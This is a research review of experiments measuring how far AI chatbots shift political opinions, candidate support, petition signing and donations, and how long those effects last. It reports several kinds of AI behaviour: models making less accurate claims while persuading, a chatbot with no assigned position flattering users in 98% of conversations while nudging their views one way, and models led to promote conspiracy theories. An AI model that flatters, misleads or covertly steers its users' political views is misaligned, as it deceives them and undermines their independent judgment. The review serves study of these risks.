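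Many of these experiments measure how much participants agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. An average rise of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

### The largest experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated a statement, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a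 200-word message it had written.

The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size | +3.5 points |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence | +2.3 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, in open models | +2.3 points |
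| The same, in commercial models | +0.6 points |
| Personalising the arguments | +0.4 points |

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one that the trained GPT-4o scored highest. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching an older version of GPT-4o, which is far larger. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%.

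Personalisation never added more than one point, even when the model knew a participant's opinion, their reasons for it and nine other facts, such as their age and party. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they found no clear benefit from interaction.

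These results count against the fear that a model needs only a few personal details to find the perfect argument. But any model in a conversation can respond to what the participant writes, so even the "impersonal" versions adapted to some extent. An advisor could also know far more than nine facts, and no experiment described here tested a model that someone had confided in for months.

### Facts, false claims and persuasion

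The models that made the most factual claims tended to be the most persuasive, but they were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. They compared some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

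The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A Llama model instructed to use fabricated information persuaded people no better than the same model without those instructions. The errors may result from having to produce many claims quickly. The most persuasive combination of methods would have moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

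However, a controller doesn't need false claims to mislead people. David Rand, a senior author of the study, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

It is also harder to show that facts persuade people than to show that telling a chatbot to use facts makes it more persuasive. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot, but those people then influence what it says. A therapist and an internet troll will have different conversations with the same chatbot. If curious people draw more facts out of a chatbot and are also more willing to change their minds, facts will look more persuasive than they are.

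### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions about policies are usually easier to change than support for a candidate. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change candidate support in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The model had instructions to stay respectful and factual, and to tailor its arguments to the participant's political preferences.

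*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations raised support for the model's candidate by two to three points out of 100. The effect was larger when the model discussed policies rather than the candidate's personality, and larger among supporters of the opposing candidate. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points.

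The researchers also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, and the effects again reached double figures. Americans had spent years forming opinions of Trump, while many Massachusetts voters had probably never thought much about psychedelics. This suggests that an advisor would have more influence on votes about a school tax or a water board than on votes in a presidential race, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

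Across countries, the models' claims supporting right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though every model had the same instruction to be truthful in both cases. An operator that told its assistant to argue equally for each side could therefore still mislead one side's supporters more.

Rand said that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change in how they intended to vote after talking to a chatbot, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the British disclosure experiment, people who knew the chatbot's purpose and instructions moved half as far as those who did not, so an advisor that concealed its aim might have more effect.

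### Newer models against advertisements and experts

Most of these models are now obsolete. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 people and compared some of them with real campaign advertising. The policies discussed were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants.

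Conversations with four AI models raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the models raised opposition by 13.6 points and a video by about 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers adjusted a figure from an earlier study. The conversations also gave people much more material than a short video could. These results show that a chatbot can persuade more than an advertisement, but not that it would do so in the same amount of a voter's time.

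The instruction to use facts slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4's effect but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 points to 12.7. Every model in the first experiment argued for the position it was given.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. The British participants didn't know whether they were writing to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of people moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

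| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. During coaching, they also saw what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

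AI's main advantage seems to be speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. An advisor that answers in a few spoken sentences may therefore be much less persuasive than these models were, at least in any one conversation.

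Participants were poor at detecting false claims. They were hardly more likely to see a persuader as dishonest when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### From opinions to actions

AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, people had to leave the survey and enter their name and email address on another website. Compared with people who had a non-political chat, those who talked about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

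AI also beat professional fundraisers. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

But effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first petition experiment, and eight persuasion strategies in the second. Those that increased support for a petition more did not reliably produce more signatures (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18, neither significant). Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for the best strategy,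 which let the model combine every technique.

This evidence is limited because all eight strategies worked about equally well at getting signatures. That left little variation for attitudes to predict, so a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. The correlations also compare strategies rather than individual people, so someone who comes to support a petition may still be more likely to sign it.

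The difference may be because opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. Likewise, an advisor might help a party by reminding only its supporters to vote, without changing anyone's opinion. A study that measured only attitudes would not detect this. However, signing a petition takes a minute and happened straight after the conversation, whereas people vote in secret, days or weeks later. None of these experiments recorded how anyone voted.

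### Opinions that shift without an order to persuade

In all the experiments above, the researchers told the AI to persuade. *The AI's Poker Face*, published in October 2026, tested what happens without that instruction. 616 British adults rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. One version had instructions to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, another that it had gone too far, and a third had no position to defend. A comparison group recorded their own views instead.

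| Version of the model | Shift compared with the recording group |
|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| "Too far" | 0.38 towards "too far" |
| No assigned position | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |

The chatbot given no position moved people about as far as the one told to hold that feminism had gone too far. Its effect equals nearly four points on a 100-point scale, a third of the effect of the most persuasive version of GPT-4o on British policy issues, where its goal was to persuade. The chatbot with no position introduced its own facts or examples in 73% of conversations, which may be how the model's leaning came through. The neutral chatbot that Fisher and colleagues tested also moved people to the left on some topics.

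This is the closest evidence so far to an ordinary conversation with an advisor, but it covers only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Whatever the model's leaning, widely accepted arguments that feminism has further to go may outnumber those that it has gone too far. Some participants may also have felt that the progressive answer was the polite one.

The model was sycophantic in 98% of the conversations where it had no position, yet users' opinions moved in one direction. An advisor can evidently flatter its users while leading them away from what they believe. The researchers found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, but so few conversations lacked sycophancy that a link would have been hard to find.

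### Gains in political knowledge

Conversations with AI can inform people as well as change their minds. In a study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues found that these conversations increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. This counts against the idea that asking a chatbot about politics generally misleads people. It also suggests that an advisor may add little to what voters could learn by searching online themselves.

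*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) offers weaker evidence of learning, because it relied on people's own ratings and didn't test what they had learned. People who tried a chatbot designed to give voting advice tended to agree that they understood the political landscape better, with a typical rating of 5 out of 7. Daily chatbot users were more than twice as likely to report a larger gain as people who rarely or never used one. The experiments with expert persuaders show that false claims can also make people feel they understand more.

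AI can also reduce false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. But Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a model reduces or increases these beliefs depends on its instructions and training.

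A voter can learn more about an issue and end up with a more slanted view of it. For example, someone who reads four true points for a school tax and one against it may do better on a quiz about the tax afterwards, but have a less balanced view of it than before.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect on opinions about policies and candidates fades within months.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
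|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British policies | One month | 36–42% |
| The American presidential election | One month | About a third |
| AI in the study of expert persuaders | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Human persuaders in the same study | Five to ten months | 5%, too little to detect |

The last two rows come from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

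Even 1.9 points suggests that at least some participants changed their minds. People in experiments sometimes say what they think the researchers want to hear, but they would be unlikely to keep that up for most of a year.

### The case for small effects

Many of the researchers who ran these experiments doubt that the effects would be as large in real life, partly because people would give a chatbot less attention. The researchers paid people to take part, and participants in the study of expert persuaders typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation. Few citizens would choose to debate housing policy with a chatbot for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues describe their petition signers as something of a captive audience.

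Most voters are also far from changing sides. Suppose a Trump supporter rates Trump at 90 and Harris at 10, and a chatbot moves them four points towards Harris. They will still vote for Trump. A shift of that size changes votes only among people who were nearly undecided, and there may be few of them. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

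The policy experiments also exaggerate how open people are to persuasion. In the study of expert persuaders, 48% of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, but the debaters had picked those policies because they expected to argue for them successfully.

Participants in these experiments heard one side and gave their opinion immediately. In a real campaign, a voter may also hear the other side that evening from a relative, a news programme or an opponent's advertisement. Since the effects also faded in the follow-ups on policies and candidates, a conversation in the spring may have almost no effect on a vote in the autumn.

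Few people use chatbots for political advice. Only about 3% of American adults wanted voting suggestions from one before the 2026 midterms. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes political use as overwhelmingly practical, with finding information, writing and working with documents making up 89.5% of what users ask for in political conversations.

### What differs for an advisor

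These are good reasons not to assume a 12-point effect across the whole electorate, but they apply less well to an advisor that someone consults every week.

**Repeated contact** could offset fading. Suppose an advisor's answers on an issue move its user by two points each month, and 40% of any shift survives until the next month. Just after the latest answer, the total approaches

2 + 0.8 + 0.32 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 3.3 points

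If the user asked every week and the effect faded at the same rate, about 81% of it would survive from one answer to the next, and the total would approach ten points. This assumes that every answer has the full effect, which is doubtful, since the advisor would run out of new arguments and the user might get bored. But if only 40% of the effect survived each month, practically nothing would be left after ten months, whereas 14% remained in the experiment, so part of the effect may last longer than the calculation allows. Hackenburg and colleagues want future research to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

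**Chosen attention** is only a partial answer to the sceptics. Nobody has to pay Adam Johnson to spend an evening on his ballot with ChatGPT, because he wants the answers. But most people who consult an advisor want a short answer to a practical question, not 37 factual claims, so each answer probably has much less effect than a conversation in these experiments. They may still encounter politics more often than election surveys suggest, because *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found that users also bring up taxation, war, the courts and state services.

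The total effect on opinions and votes depends most on whether advisors **lean in the same direction**. Rival campaigns partly cancel each other out, as do a thousand human advisors with different opinions. If one company's model leans the same way for all its users, the effects add up. Competition between companies would reduce the total effect only if their models leaned in different directions. If one advisor has 60% of users and moves them to the left, and another has 40% and moves them equally far to the right, the net effect is a fifth of what it would be if both leaned left. In most studies, the leading models lean the same way.

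This argument would be weaker if the advisor adapted to its users, because the common slant would then mostly reach people whose politics the advisor couldn't infer. But those people may include many undecided voters.

### An estimate in votes

Suppose a million people vote in an election between two candidates, 5% of them consult an advisor with such a slant, and 2% of those switch to the candidate it favors because of the slant. Of the 50,000 people who consult it, 1,000 switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If half of all voters consulted such an advisor and the same share switched, the margin would change by two points.

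change in margin = 2 × share who consult an advisor × net share of them who switch

| Voters who consult an advisor | 0.2% switch | 2% switch | 4% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 0.2 points | 2 points | 4 points |

The last column uses Rand's figure of one American in 25, on the generous assumption that all of them switched from the other candidate to the one the AI promoted. A slanted answer to an ordinary question would probably persuade fewer people than a chatbot instructed to persuade, so the first column may be more realistic. In that case, an AI with few users would affect the outcome only in an extremely close race.

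The share of voters who consult an advisor is the easier figure to measure, but survey designers would have to decide which conversations count. Few people ask how to vote, but many more ask about rents, hospitals or taxes, and slanted answers to those questions could also affect their vote.

Nobody knows what share of users would switch their vote because of an AI advisor. An estimate must measure the net shift. For example, if 3% of users move towards one candidate and 1% towards the other, the net shift is 2%. The estimate must also include only changes that last until election day, and exclude people who would have switched anyway after reading the same arguments elsewhere. Someone who stays at home instead of voting changes the margin by one vote, while someone who switches between the two candidates changes it by two.

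Researchers could measure how far an AI advisor moves votes by giving some people a slanted advisor and others a balanced one for several months before an election, then asking how they voted. The experiment might itself affect the election result. A fictional ballot measure would avoid that problem, but it would probably overstate the effect, because participants would have no party loyalties, campaign or real consequences to hold them to their opinions.
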